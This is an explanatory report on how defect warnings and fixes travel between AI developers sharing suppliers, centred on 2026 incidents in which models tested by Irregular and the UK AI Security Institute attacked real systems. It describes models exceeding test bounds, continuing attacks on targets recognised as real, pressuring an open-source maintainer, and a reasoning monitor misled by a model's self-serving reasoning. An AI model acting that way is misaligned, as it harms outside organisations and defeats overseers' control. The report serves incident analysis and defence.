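# How safety fixes and known defects spread between AI developers that share components or suppliers

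## What AI developers share, and how news of a defect travels

AI developers hire the company Irregular to measure how well their models can break into computer systems. In the spring of 2026, Irregular left a supposedly sealed test environment open to the internet, and models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google attacked real systems from inside it. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, reported that Irregular told the developers in late July and that the four companies then told the public one at a time, over seven weeks.

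Companies that build large AI models compete with one another, but they use the same few kinds of chip, run the same open-source programs and hire the same outside firms. A defect is a fault in a component, service or procedure that can cause harm, whether or not it has done so yet. If the defect is in something developers share, it can be present in several of their systems at once, and whoever finds it first has information the others need. What happens next depends on whom the finder tells, and on whether the others receive news of the defect along with the fix (a change that removes the defect or limits its effect) or only the fix.

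### Chips, software and outside firms

Anthropic runs its Claude models on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Each kind of chip needs a compiler, which translates the developer's code into instructions for that chip. A fault in the compiler can affect any customer whose code triggers it.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes one such fault in unusual detail. To write text, Claude computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and picks from among the most likely. On TPUs, Anthropic used a fast, approximate routine to find those tokens, and for certain batch sizes and model configurations the routine returned completely wrong results. An earlier patch had hidden this fault. Anthropic had added the patch in December 2024 because its TPU servers were occasionally dropping the most probable token. In August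 2025 its engineers traced the dropped tokens to a mismatch between 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic, corrected it and removed the patch. The fault in the approximate routine then began to degrade some of Claude's answers. Anthropic switched to an exact routine and sent the engineers who had developed the approximate one a short program that reproduced the error.

Open-source software spreads defects more widely still, since anyone may install it. One example is vLLM, an inference server, which runs a trained model and answers requests to it. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-27893*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, two files in vLLM allowed code bundled with a model to run even when the user had explicitly disabled this. Anyone who could get a user to load a malicious model could then run code on that user's machine. *CVE-2026-4944*, from the software company Red Hat,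 covers what looks like the same flaw. It lists the models whose users were exposed, Nvidia's NemotronVL and Kimi K2.5 from the unrelated Chinese developer Moonshot AI, along with two commercial Red Hat products that include vLLM.

AI developers also share firms that sell data and testing. Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers and other specialists to produce training data, and its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Mercor had suffered a breach connected with LiteLLM, an open-source program that lets an application connect to many companies' models through one interface. Attackers had planted code in LiteLLM to steal passwords and keys. According to unconfirmed reports, the breach exposed customers' datasets and details of their secret projects. If those reports are right, a developer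 that had never installed LiteLLM could still lose data through it because its supplier had installed it.

Developers use both companies, such as Irregular, and public bodies for testing. OpenAI (2026) later disclosed that in July 2026, while the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was running break-in exercises on models from OpenAI and another developer, models from both went beyond the bounds of the test.

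### Five routes

News of a defect can pass from supplier to customer, between rivals, through a public notice, through an unexplained change to code or hardware, or through a report to an authority. News of a single defect often takes several of these routes in turn. Informal spread is the movement of a warning or fix by private contact, customer notice or copying, where no legal duty requires it.

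When a supplier tells its customers about a defect, at first only they learn of it, and the news can take days to reach them. AISI detected unusual activity on July 28 and contained it within about an hour, but OpenAI heard about it on August 3. Irregular told OpenAI about a separate problem of its own on July 29, and OpenAI published both cases on August 4. The notices themselves stay in private files, and a public record exists only if someone involved decides to publish, as OpenAI and AISI both did. Mercor promised to keep customers informed "directly as appropriate", which does not commit it to a public account.

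The information can also start with a customer. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), its staff found the intrusions in their own logs on July 24 and told Irregular on July 27, two days before Irregular told OpenAI. The supplier is well placed to pass on a warning because it knows who else uses the faulty component, while its customers may not. It may also have reasons to keep those names private. On August 7, when three developers had already been publicly named, an Irregular spokesperson declined to answer when Martin asked whether any other client had met the same problem (*Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, 2026). Google confirmed its own case in September. Irregular explained in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that it had held back its account until the relevant customers had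 commented, out of respect for their processes.

Competing developers can tell each other about a defect directly, without going through the supplier. This is called peer disclosure, and it usually happens in confidence, between the finder and engineers or security staff the finder trusts. A phone call could pass on the news in minutes, but how long it takes in practice is unknown because hardly any of it is public. The most formal arrangement is described in the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. All members of that industry body have signed the agreement, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The Forum's *Progress Update* described plans to circulate material too sensitive to release publicly. Confidentiality may well be right for instructions on how to defeat a safeguard, but it leaves outsiders with very little to check.

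A public notice reaches everybody, attackers included. Most notices about software carry a CVE number. A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is a uniquely numbered entry in the public catalogue of known software and hardware vulnerabilities, and its main use is to give everyone the same name for the same flaw. For example, the Linux distributor Debian has a page on another vLLM flaw, *CVE-2026-22807*, that links the number to the records of Red Hat, Ubuntu, SUSE, the EU's cybersecurity agency and several others. The system isn't perfect, since what seems to be one vLLM flaw has two numbers, but it does leave a dated history. NVD's *CVE-2026-41523* (2026) shows that the entry arrived from GitHub on the evening of June 22, 2026, and that government analysts added the range of affected versions on June 24.

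Flaws are normally handled in private before a notice appears. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the maker of the flawed product first and publishes after a fix is ready or a deadline has passed. The embargo is the period in which those who know of the flaw agree to keep it secret. Infosecurity Magazine's *Warning Over High-Risk Security Vulnerabilities in Widely Used LLM Gateway* describes two flaws in LiteLLM that let any account holder take over the program. The security company Check Point told LiteLLM's makers about them, and users had a repaired version to install when Check Point's findings came out on October 13, 2026. The Hacker News' *Ollama Out-of-Bounds Read Vulnerability Allows Remote Process Memory Leak* (2026) describes two flaws in the Windows updater of Ollama, a popular program for running language models on one's own computer. The security firm Striga disclosed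 them on January 27, 2026, and published after ninety days passed without a fix. Without a deadline, a maker could keep its users uninformed indefinitely by doing nothing, but publishing before a fix exists also alerts attackers to the flaw.

Acting on a notice takes far longer than the few minutes needed to publish it. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* (2026) describes a flaw that became public in April 2026. In June the US cybersecurity agency CISA confirmed that attackers were using it and gave federal civilian agencies until June 22 to deal with it. At first an attacker seemed to need a valid key to the system, but researchers at Horizon3.ai showed that a second flaw, in a library that LiteLLM depends on, removed that requirement, so an operator who had judged the risk to be low in April would have been wrong by June.

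Some public notices are postmortems, accounts by an organisation of what went wrong in its own systems and why. LiteLLM's makers published one within days of an attack in October 2026. According to the summary in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026), the company accidentally exposed a file containing a master key in May, noticed and removed the file, but never revoked the key. An attacker used the key five months later, and users downloaded the resulting malicious version about 49,000 times. Other operators can learn from this account even if they have never used LiteLLM. A notice can also prompt rivals to act quickly. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later, Anthropic began the log review that found the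 trouble at Irregular, which was a different fault in a different place.

Sometimes a maker alters a few lines of code or revises a chip without announcing why, and everyone who takes the new version receives the fix without learning that there was a defect. Some users update the same day, and others never do. Anyone who copied the old code into their own project doesn't receive the fix. The Hacker News' *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs Exposing Meta, Nvidia, and Microsoft Inference Frameworks* (2025) describes a fault that spread through this kind of copying. In one of the affected programs, vLLM, the maintainers made a newer engine the default and left the old code unrepaired. Anyone can find an unannounced change in open-source software by comparing the two versions, but the record of a change to a closed product stays with the maker. An unreported fix is a repair that someone makes or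 passes on without telling the regulator or the public that there was a defect. Another hazard is that people may remove a fix without knowing everything it does, as happened at Anthropic with the company's own patch of December 2024.

The last possibility is an incident report, which a company sends to a public authority after an event. The law usually requires the report and sets a deadline, which determines how quickly the authority learns of the event. The authority learns first and may be the only one to learn, unless it publishes the report or warns other companies. The report also leaves a dated record outside the company's control, which later investigators can request.

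### Sharing, reporting and responding

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, an issue brief of May 12, 2026, distinguishes three activities that discussions of AI safety tend to treat as one. Information sharing is the continuing exchange of safety-relevant knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. Its purpose is learning and prevention, and it goes in several directions, generally before anything has gone wrong. Incident reporting means formally notifying a designated authority that a qualifying event has taken place. Its purpose is oversight, and it goes one way, within a defined period after the event. Incident response is the work of containing and recovering from an incident in real time, done mostly by the affected company's own technical, legal and security teams.

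Irregular's case illustrates the differences between response, reporting and information sharing. Disabling the faulty evaluation and going through the logs was response, and notifying a government body would have been reporting. The message to OpenAI was closest to information sharing, but it fits poorly with the Forum's description of sharing as proactive because a specific event prompted it. An unreported fix fits that description even less, since it is a response without any sharing.

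The Frontier Model Forum wants the three kept apart because companies will share less if joining a sharing group exposes them to reporting duties. It also warns that if the law defines an incident too broadly, trivial reports will obscure serious ones. It objects to deadlines that assume the cause has already been fully analyzed, and concludes that near-misses and early warning signs generally belong in voluntary channels. The Forum's members are among the companies that reporting laws would bind, so one would expect it to prefer narrow duties. In slides for a workshop two days later, it makes clear that it takes no part in mandatory reporting. Its worry that companies will share less is still reasonable.

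But this arrangement is a particular problem for shared components, because duties that begin with an incident don't cover a defect that has not yet caused one. A patch hid the fault in the TPU routine for about eight months, during which there was no incident to report. Under the Forum's scheme, other users of the same compiler would have been warned only if someone had understood the fault and chosen to tell them.

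### Why successes are hard to count

Informal warnings about defects mostly come to light when they fail to reach the right people and an accident leads an inquiry or a court to open the files. When a warning works, there is no accident to investigate, and the messages stay private. The known cases therefore overrepresent failures, and nobody can use them to estimate how often informal warnings fail.

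The public evidence about AI supports this. The Frontier Model Forum claims that a year of exchange among its members has produced "concrete safety and security improvements". This may be true, but the Forum names none of them. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), an outside assessment by a group that campaigns on AI risk, called the details of the agreement's implementation and use "unclear". The exchange between Anthropic and the compiler's engineers probably succeeded, but it is public only because users had complained for weeks and Anthropic decided to explain what had happened. Anthropic added that it does not usually share this much detail about its infrastructure. Engineers at other companies presumably send similar messages to chip makers all the time, but outsiders cannot tell how many.

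Some failures also go uncounted. Two of the three organisations that Claude broke into had not noticed the intrusion when Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic found the intrusions only by searching 141,006 test runs. Irregular estimated that such events occur in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually hundreds of steps in. They are hard to spot in the logs because the models are instructed to attack, so nearly everything looks like an attack.

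## One testing company and four AI developers: the Irregular incidents of 2026

Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, builds imitation computer networks and has AI models attack them, so that developers can learn what a new model can do before releasing it. When Irregular (2025) announced $80 million in funding, it said that OpenAI had cited its evaluations in the safety documents for o3, o4-mini and GPT-5, and that Anthropic had used its SOLVE framework to assess the cyber risks of Claude 4. The UK government used SOLVE too. Irregular probably handles unreleased models from more developers than anyone else in the industry.

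Most of the tests that went wrong were capture-the-flag evaluations, in which a model must break into a simulated system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Before a release, Irregular typically runs thousands of simulations within 48 to 72 hours, on the new model and at least one other for comparison. It sometimes deliberately allows internet access, because real attackers have it and a test without it can understate the danger.

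In these tests, the internet connection was open by mistake. Anthropic had told Claude in its instructions that the environment was a simulation with no internet access, and OpenAI's models were given the same false information. One test, which asked the model to help a disloyal employee get into a company's database, had a second fault. The name Irregular's engineers had invented for the company belonged to a real website. Irregular normally checks invented names against real companies, but it missed this one. A model that got stuck inside the simulated network could search for the name online, find the real site and attack it.

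Models from all four developers broke into real systems. Anthropic says its models used basic methods, and that the worst result was stolen login details and access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. Another Claude model published harmful software in a public code library. The software stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. Faced with signs that a target was real, one Anthropic model stopped its attack, while another identified the company as real and continued.

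Anthropic attributed the open connection to a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular, while OpenAI attributed it to a misconfigured environment. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, told a Bloomberg conference on November 3 that Irregular had not configured the isolation controls for these tests, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access*, which relays Bloomberg's report. He mentioned time pressure and said the company fixed the problem the same day. His account fits the evidence better than Anthropic's, because two customers are unlikely to have misunderstood Irregular in the same way unless the misunderstanding began with Irregular.

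"The same day" can only mean the day Irregular found out, because the fault had existed for months. The earliest known case was in January 2026, Google's was in May, and Meta's was in early July.

### How the news travelled

Neither Irregular nor Anthropic knew about the open connection until OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face breach prompted Anthropic to go through its own logs.

Most of the dates below come from the companies. On August 7, Martin reported Meta's confirmation as that week's news. Blaze Media's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026) gives August 14 as the date of Irregular's postmortem. Constantin recounts Bloomberg's story about Google.

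| Date (2026) | Step | What it depended on |
|---|---|---|
| July 21 | OpenAI publishes its account of the Hugging Face breach | A separate incident at OpenAI |
| July 23–24 | Anthropic reviews 141,006 test runs, halts its cyber tests and finds three incidents in six runs | OpenAI's public account |
| July 27 | Anthropic notifies Irregular and contacts the organisations that Claude attacked | Anthropic's log review |
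| July 29 | Irregular notifies OpenAI; Meta and Google also hear in late July | Anthropic's notice to Irregular |
| July 30 | Anthropic publishes | Anthropic's log review |
| August 4 | OpenAI publishes | Irregular's notice to OpenAI |
| About August 5 | Meta confirms its case | Irregular's notice to Meta |
| August 14 | Irregular publishes its postmortem | Public statements by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta |
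| September 18 | Bloomberg reports that Google has confirmed its case | Irregular's notice to Google |

OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face breach led it to learn, within eight days, of an unrelated fault involving its own models. If OpenAI had kept the breach quiet, it is hard to see who would have found the open connection that summer. There had been at least one outside sign, when the code library's automatic security checks removed the harmful package that Claude had uploaded, but nobody seems to have traced the package back to a test.

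Private notification was quick, with one gap. Anthropic stopped its own cyber tests on Thursday, July 23, and had identified all three incidents by Friday, but it didn't notify Irregular until Monday. Any tests other customers ran that weekend would have run with the connection still open. No public account describes harm from the delay, and Anthropic may have wanted to be sure of its facts first. But because the fault was in a supplier's system, it would have taken little effort to phone Irregular on Thursday and suggest checking its network settings.

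Irregular then took two days to reach OpenAI. It also told OpenAI that other labs had had related incidents in the same test environment, as OpenAI mentioned in its August 4 publication. So by early August, at least some customers had learned from Irregular that the problem was wider than the public knew.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. The rate in Irregular's tests was probably higher, because Anthropic's total covers all the evaluation runs in which it thought Claude could have got online, and Irregular is only one of its testing partners. Irregular's estimate of fewer than one in 10,000 is consistent with this, but Irregular does not give the number of simulations or incidents behind it.

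### One scenario or several

Irregular wrote in its postmortem that the issue came from a single evaluation scenario, and that all the later disclosures concerned the same underlying issue that a customer had made public on July 30. That customer, Anthropic, had written that each of its three incidents involved a different scenario. In one, Claude attacked the real site that shared the fictional company's name. In another, it published the harmful package, expecting the fictional company to install it. In the third, it couldn't reach its intended target, so it scanned about 9,000 addresses for others and broke into one company's application. The shared name explains only the attack on the real site.

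Irregular may have meant the open connection when it wrote of "the issue". One open connection could well explain every case, but then the problem didn't originate in a single scenario. If Irregular meant the clash of names, a single scenario does explain OpenAI's case, which OpenAI describes in those terms, but not two of Anthropic's three. Irregular seems to have switched between the two meanings. It said it would mainly discuss the clash of names, but elsewhere in the same post it attributed most of the issues it had found to internet access controls.

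Google's case makes the single scenario even harder to accept. Irregular described two sites, a real one with the matching name and another with a similar name that a model strayed to once. But Google later confirmed that Gemini had broken into systems at three companies, and Irregular told reporters that this was also part of the same issue.

The difference affects what a customer looks for. A developer that hears about one scenario with an unlucky company name will search its logs for that name. At Anthropic, that search would have missed two of the six runs, including the one in which outside systems ran harmful software. If a developer hears that the connection was open, it has to search every test that Irregular built for it. The difference also affects what has to be repaired. Irregular says that it disabled the affected evaluation, which would not be enough if the connection was also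 open in others, although it assured OpenAI that none of the issues was still active.

### The wait and the missing total

At the top of its postmortem, Irregular said it had waited for public comments from all relevant customers. Further down, it wrote of giving "some of the relevant parties" time to finish. Google had not commented by August 14 and didn't for another five weeks. Irregular has confirmed that it told the affected developers in late July, so it must have known in mid-August that a fourth developer was affected. Irregular may have meant "relevant" more narrowly, but it didn't explain how. Anyone relying on the opening summary would have concluded that the list of three was complete.

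There is a reasonable case for letting customers disclose incidents first. A tester that announces a client's incident before the client has checked the facts may get them wrong or break a confidentiality agreement. Developers might then be less willing to share unreleased models. Irregular also had commercial reasons to be careful. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that outside evaluators face an imbalance of power with the AI companies they assess, as well as potential conflicts of interest. A tester that depends on a handful of developers for its income will find it hard to hurry any of them, and if it waits for them all, the slowest one determines when the full list comes out. Irregular didn't wait for the slowest customer, but it also didn't say that one was missing. It could have written that four customers were affected and three had commented,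 but presumably it didn't because that would have prompted people to try to identify the fourth.

Irregular's position on the number of incidents shifted a little. Its spokesperson said on August 7 that the investigation was still going on. A week later, Irregular mentioned only "a handful of cases" in the postmortem. It argued that the published cases were "not materially separate incidents", which makes a total seem unnecessary.

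The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* collected the replies of several security specialists. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident". He is right, because one open connection can lead to any number of break-ins, each with a victim who needs to be told and may have data to recover. Woodward also pointed out that Irregular had given three explanations for the clash of names: a human oversight, a site too obscure to find, and the risk that somebody registers a matching name after the test is written. He thought that Irregular's proposed remedy, checking the names again before every run, would directly address only the last. That seems slightly harsh, since a repeated check might also catch a name that the first one missed. His broader complaint, which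 is harder to answer, is that Irregular gave no dates, named nobody as responsible for the corrections and gave outsiders no criteria for telling whether they had worked.

Irregular said that existing tools are poor at monitoring this kind of test. Justin Elze of the security consultancy TrustedSec thought that Irregular should have solved that problem before it offered testing as a service. The Record was wrong to criticise Irregular for not saying whether it had notified the outside organisations. Irregular writes in its post that it made sure the affected parties were notified.

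Nobody outside Irregular can work out the total number of victims from what its customers have published. Anthropic now counts seven runs and Google three companies, while OpenAI and Meta have each described one site. Models from different developers attacked the same domain, so adding these figures would count some victims more than once. After the postmortem, Irregular's co-founder Omer Nevo told Calcalist, in *We still have a lot to improve*, that the company had investigated "what happened and what all the effects were". If so, it presumably knows the total.

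Nevo also said that the company was turning its attention from what had happened to how the industry should prepare for stronger models. The main result was to be a white paper on how to run such tests safely, including when a test should have internet access at all, which Irregular had promised by early August. EconoTimes reported on November 3 that the paper still had no publication date. Irregular did publish a position paper around the time of Nevo's interview, but Calcalist describes its subject as the uneven abilities of current AI models.

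### A fourth incident, from January

Anthropic's first count was incomplete as well. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026), published on September 9, added a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had wanted to publish quickly in July and had used an AI agent to search its logs. The search missed a set of tests that also had internet access. Anthropic found them in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.

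The January incident almost certainly took place in an environment Irregular had built. Anthropic writes that the same partner built the evaluations in all four cases, and in July it had named Irregular as the partner in the other three. The earliest incident in the July account dated from April, so the fault is about three months older than it first appeared. A developer that started its own search at April would have to search the earlier months too.

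Anthropic looked again, in about 481 million transcripts. A first scan searched for traces of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. This is reassuring, but an AI reviewer can be misled by the reasoning of the model it reviews. Anthropic tested another kind of monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning after the event, and found that it would have missed the case of the harmful package. The monitor accepted the model's persistent reasoning that everything around it was simulated.

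Anthropic also took back part of its explanation. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a model failure, mainly because Claude kept describing the internet as a simulation in its reasoning. By September it had concluded that this reasoning was biased, that Claude had discounted plenty of evidence to the contrary, and that the models had also been reckless. It conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said. This bears on Irregular's claim in its postmortem that the incident revealed nothing particularly notable about any specific model's behaviour. That may be true of the models' hacking skills, which were ordinary, but it is harder to defend for their behaviour, because Anthropic rates these cases as more serious than anything of the kind it had reported before.

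Anthropic's July account got the number of incidents and part of the cause wrong. It was still more useful than no account, because it gave the number of runs Anthropic had searched, whom the company had told and when, and what had gone wrong in each case. These details later made it possible to see exactly which parts needed correcting.

METR is now investigating all four incidents. Its agreement with Anthropic gives it access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information with it. The first term was eight weeks, with an option to extend. If counted from September 9, that term ended in early November, and METR doesn't appear to have published any findings by the middle of the month. It has published a review of a different Anthropic document, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk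 Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report of August, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication, although it made no redactions. The reviewers expect different terms for future work.

METR (2026) also checked its own evaluations and reported in a security update on August 31 that an initial scan had found no evidence of AI agents hacking outsiders.

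### The AI Security Institute's runs in the same week

While Anthropic was preparing its notice to Irregular, AISI had trouble with a test of its own. It ran one cyber evaluation 122 times between July 25 and 28, using seven models, according to Shivam in *UK's AI watchdog catches Anthropic and OpenAI's agent going rogue in test*. In 10 of the runs, a model acted on the live internet against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, a model tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and pressured its maintainer, who refused the change.

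The cause was different from Irregular's. Everyone involved knew the models had internet access, which AISI had provided deliberately so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. OpenAI reports that the instructions listed the networks the models could attack and several systems they could not, but didn't explain what they were allowed to do on the open internet. The weak points were this gap in the instructions and the lack of finer controls on the traffic.

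Sharing a tester also connected two competitors' models in a way neither developer can have expected. One developer's model had left an access token for a code-sharing site publicly accessible, and OpenAI's model found and used it.

AISI's own monitoring detected the activity on July 28, while the evaluation was still running. By August 4, the day after OpenAI learned of it, AISI had published its *Incident Report* and both developers had issued statements. AISI also reviewed its older tests, and iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reported that AISI had by then scanned about 40,000 past transcripts.

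Irregular was faster than AISI at telling a developer. It notified OpenAI two days after hearing from Anthropic, while AISI took six days after detecting the activity. But AISI informed the public sooner, publishing a week after detection and giving the names of the models, the number of incidents and the detection times. Irregular published its own account 18 days after Anthropic's notice and included none of these details, and 53 days passed before the public knew about all four of its customers.

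AISI had an easier job. It had 122 runs to examine where Irregular had many thousands, and the models it tested misbehaved in about one run in twelve. It is also a government body and does not depend on fees from the companies whose models it tests. But AISI's report shows that a tester can name the models it tested within about a day of telling at least one of their developers, and the developers did not seem to object. Anthropic and OpenAI published their own accounts, and OpenAI thanked AISI.

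AISI had already described its improvements to sandboxing and monitoring. On October 23, it published a further study of why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did (AISI, 2026).

### What a tester owes its past customers

Several organisations have since written rules for how to run such tests. Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models and resumed them at the end of August under new conditions, described in ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*. Testers must use hardened environments without internet access and monitor them continuously. Before a test, they must let the model look for weaknesses in the environment under close human supervision and check whether the task can be solved. Anthropic imposes these conditions on all its outside testers, so companies that had no part in Irregular's mistake must also take precautions learned from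 it.

The Australian government published *Securing AI testing environments* on November 12, with similar advice for anyone who tests AI agents on cyber tasks. It warns against relying on instructions to the model, or on the model's built-in safeguards, to keep a test contained. Both Anthropic and OpenAI had such an instruction in place at Irregular, but it was a false statement about the internet.

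These rules should make another open connection less likely, but they don't specify what a tester must do when it finds out in July that its setup was faulty in January. Irregular told its customers quickly, but it is not publicly known whether any contract required it to. A columnist in SC Media, a trade publication for security professionals, has proposed three contract terms to deal with this.

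One term would require a dated record of every test run, listing the version of the test environment, the actual network access, the permitted targets, the settings of the model and its safeguards, and whether customers shared the environment. Another would widen the tester's duty to notify customers. Most contracts require notice only if something happened in the customer's own test, for example if someone gained access to its data. Under the columnist's proposal, a tester that finds a serious fault in a setup must tell every customer whose tests used it, even if the fault came to light in work for someone else. The last term would give customers the right to have their past runs checked against the faulty setup and to receive the result.

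The columnist would limit the duty to material faults in something the customer's runs had actually used, since testers might fear having to announce every small bug. The record would not need to contain anything about other customers. Although Irregular informed its customers without fuss, the columnist still wants a contract term because the largest developers tend to get such information through their working relationship with the tester, and a smaller customer may not.

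These terms would probably have helped even Anthropic. It missed the January incident because it had to guess which of its tests could have reached the internet, and an AI agent guessed wrong. With a proper record of the runs, Irregular could have given Anthropic a list of the affected ones on July 28 or soon after, and the list would have included the January tests. The record would also have shown which tests had the connection open, so the dispute over whether there was one scenario or several probably would not have arisen.

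The record would have to come from the network itself, though, because everyone at Irregular believed the tests were offline, and a form filled in by hand would have repeated the mistake. The proposed terms would not have revealed the fault any sooner, since a tester can only report what it has found. Notices under these terms would also go only to the tester and its customers. The organisations that the models attacked have no contract with either, so they would still depend on somebody deciding to tell them.

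## Copied code and shared packages in AI software

Irregular could warn its customers because it knew who they were. Open-source maintainers often don't know who has installed their software, and they know even less about who has copied parts of it into other programs. In 2024 and 2025, Oligo Security found the same fault in several widely used inference servers and named it ShadowMQ. Oligo sells software that detects attacks on running programs, so it has a commercial reason to make such faults sound alarming. Still, most of the projects it contacted accepted the finding and changed their code.

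### Why the code was unsafe

An inference server usually divides the work of running a large model among several processes, sometimes across several machines. These processes constantly send each other requests, settings and results. In Python, these are objects, which are structures in the computer's memory, and a process can't send an object over a network directly. The sender converts the object into a string of bytes, and the receiver rebuilds it from them.

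Python includes a tool, pickle, that saves an object as bytes containing instructions for rebuilding it. These instructions can call functions with whatever inputs the sender chooses, which lets pickle handle almost any object. But the receiving computer carries out the instructions as it reads them, so the sender can run code on it. Inspecting the rebuilt object doesn't help, because by then the code has run.

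Using pickle is tolerable if only trusted processes can send messages. The servers Oligo examined received pickled messages over unauthenticated network connections through ZeroMQ, a messaging library. Anyone who could reach such a connection could run code on the server, and from there steal the model, read users' prompts or move on to other machines. Oligo searched the internet for the greeting that ZeroMQ programs send and found thousands of open connections. Some clearly belonged to working inference servers, but Oligo doesn't say how many. An open connection carries this risk only if the program behind it uses pickle.

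The mistake is easy to make because `recv_pyobj`, a function in ZeroMQ's Python library, receives a message and unpickles it in one step. A programmer can therefore use pickle without calling it directly. According to Oligo, documentation rarely warns of the danger.

### From one server to the next

Oligo first noticed the function in Llama Stack, Meta's toolkit for building applications on its models. Meta fixed it in October 2024. Oligo then looked through other companies' server software and found nearly identical code in vLLM, SGLang, Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM and Modular's Max Server.

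The evidence of copying is strongest for SGLang, where the vulnerable file begins "Adapted from vLLM". Modular's Max Server borrowed code from both vLLM and SGLang, so some of it may have passed from vLLM through SGLang. Oligo does not trace Meta's or Nvidia's code to another project, and their engineers may have chosen the same convenient function on their own. Better records of copied code could have helped SGLang and Modular, but would not have helped a company that made the mistake independently.

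| Project | CVE | Repair | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Llama Stack | CVE-2024-50050 | October 2024 | JSON replaces pickle |
| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | May 2025 | A newer engine becomes the default |
| Nvidia TensorRT-LLM | CVE-2025-23254 | May 2025 | Pickle stays, but the receiver checks who sent the message |
| Modular Max Server | CVE-2025-60455 | June 2025 | msgpack replaces pickle |
| SGLang | None until March 2026 | Incomplete in November 2025 | Change to msgpack under way in July 2026 |
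| Microsoft Sarathi-Serve | None known | None by November 2025 | None |

Meta and Modular removed the cause by switching from pickle to JSON and msgpack, which hold only data, such as numbers, text and lists, so a message can't make the receiver call a function. Programmers must then write code to convert each kind of object they want to send. Nvidia kept pickle and added an HMAC, a short code that the sender computes from the message and a secret key. The receiver repeats the calculation and discards the message if the results differ. This blocks messages from people without the key and probably took much less rewriting, but anyone who obtains the key, or takes over a process that holds it, can still run code on the other processes. The vLLM fix protects operators only as long as they stay on the new engine.

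### Why Meta's notice did not warn the others

A CVE entry identifies a product and a range of versions. *CVE-2026-3059* (2026), a page about a later flaw from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists one product, SGLang, versions 0.5.5 to 0.5.9. Security tools compare such entries with the packages on a machine and send an alert when they match.

Meta's vulnerability entry covered Llama Stack, so it triggered no alerts for operators of vLLM or TensorRT-LLM, which were fixed seven months later. When vLLM got its own entry in May 2025, operators of SGLang got no alert either. SGLang's copy of the file named vLLM in a comment at the top, but the scanning tools match package names, not comments.

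Meta's notice could have led engineers at other projects to wonder whether their own servers did the same thing, but there's no sign that it did. Those projects learned of the fault because Oligo searched their code and reported it to them one at a time. This worked well for the three that made repairs in May and June 2025, but it depended on one security company deciding that other projects probably had the same fault.

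Projects that copy code can follow up a security notice more easily than the projects they copy from. The vLLM maintainers had no list of the projects that had copied their code, but SGLang's maintainers could have found every borrowed file by searching their own code for "Adapted from". This search would have taken minutes each time vLLM published a security notice. The same method would have worked for Modular only if Modular had kept similar comments and followed both vLLM and SGLang.

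### SGLang since November 2025

Until March 2026, SGLang had no CVE for this pattern, so a scanner could not have flagged it even under SGLang's own name. That month, the security company Orca Security published three flaws. It had tried to reach the maintainers through the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a US organisation that helps people who find software flaws coordinate with the software's makers. The maintainers had not replied, and there was no patch. Version 0.5.10 later fixed at least one of the three flaws, according to vuln.today (2026), a site that collects vulnerability data.

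CERT/CC's *SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability* (2026) covers three more flaws, found by another researcher. CERT/CC contacted the maintainers on April 2 and published on May 18, again having received no reply or patch. CERT/CC's *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026), published on July 16, describes one more. Six of these seven flaws involve rebuilding objects from unchecked data, each in a different part of the program. Most affect only servers with a particular feature switched on, so many ordinary installations were probably safe.

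By July the maintainers had started to move SGLang to msgpack, which should eventually fix the whole group. But CERT/CC found that the setting that chooses the format still defaulted to pickle, so an operator could have the safer code installed without using it. vLLM's maintainers, by contrast, had turned the new engine on for everyone. SGLang's own list of adopters includes xAI, Nvidia, AMD and the cloud services of Google, Microsoft and Amazon, but it doesn't show how any of them has configured the program.

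Microsoft doesn't appear to have announced a fix for Sarathi-Serve. It is a research framework, so there may be few working servers at risk, but anyone can copy its code.

### The LiteLLM package of March 2026

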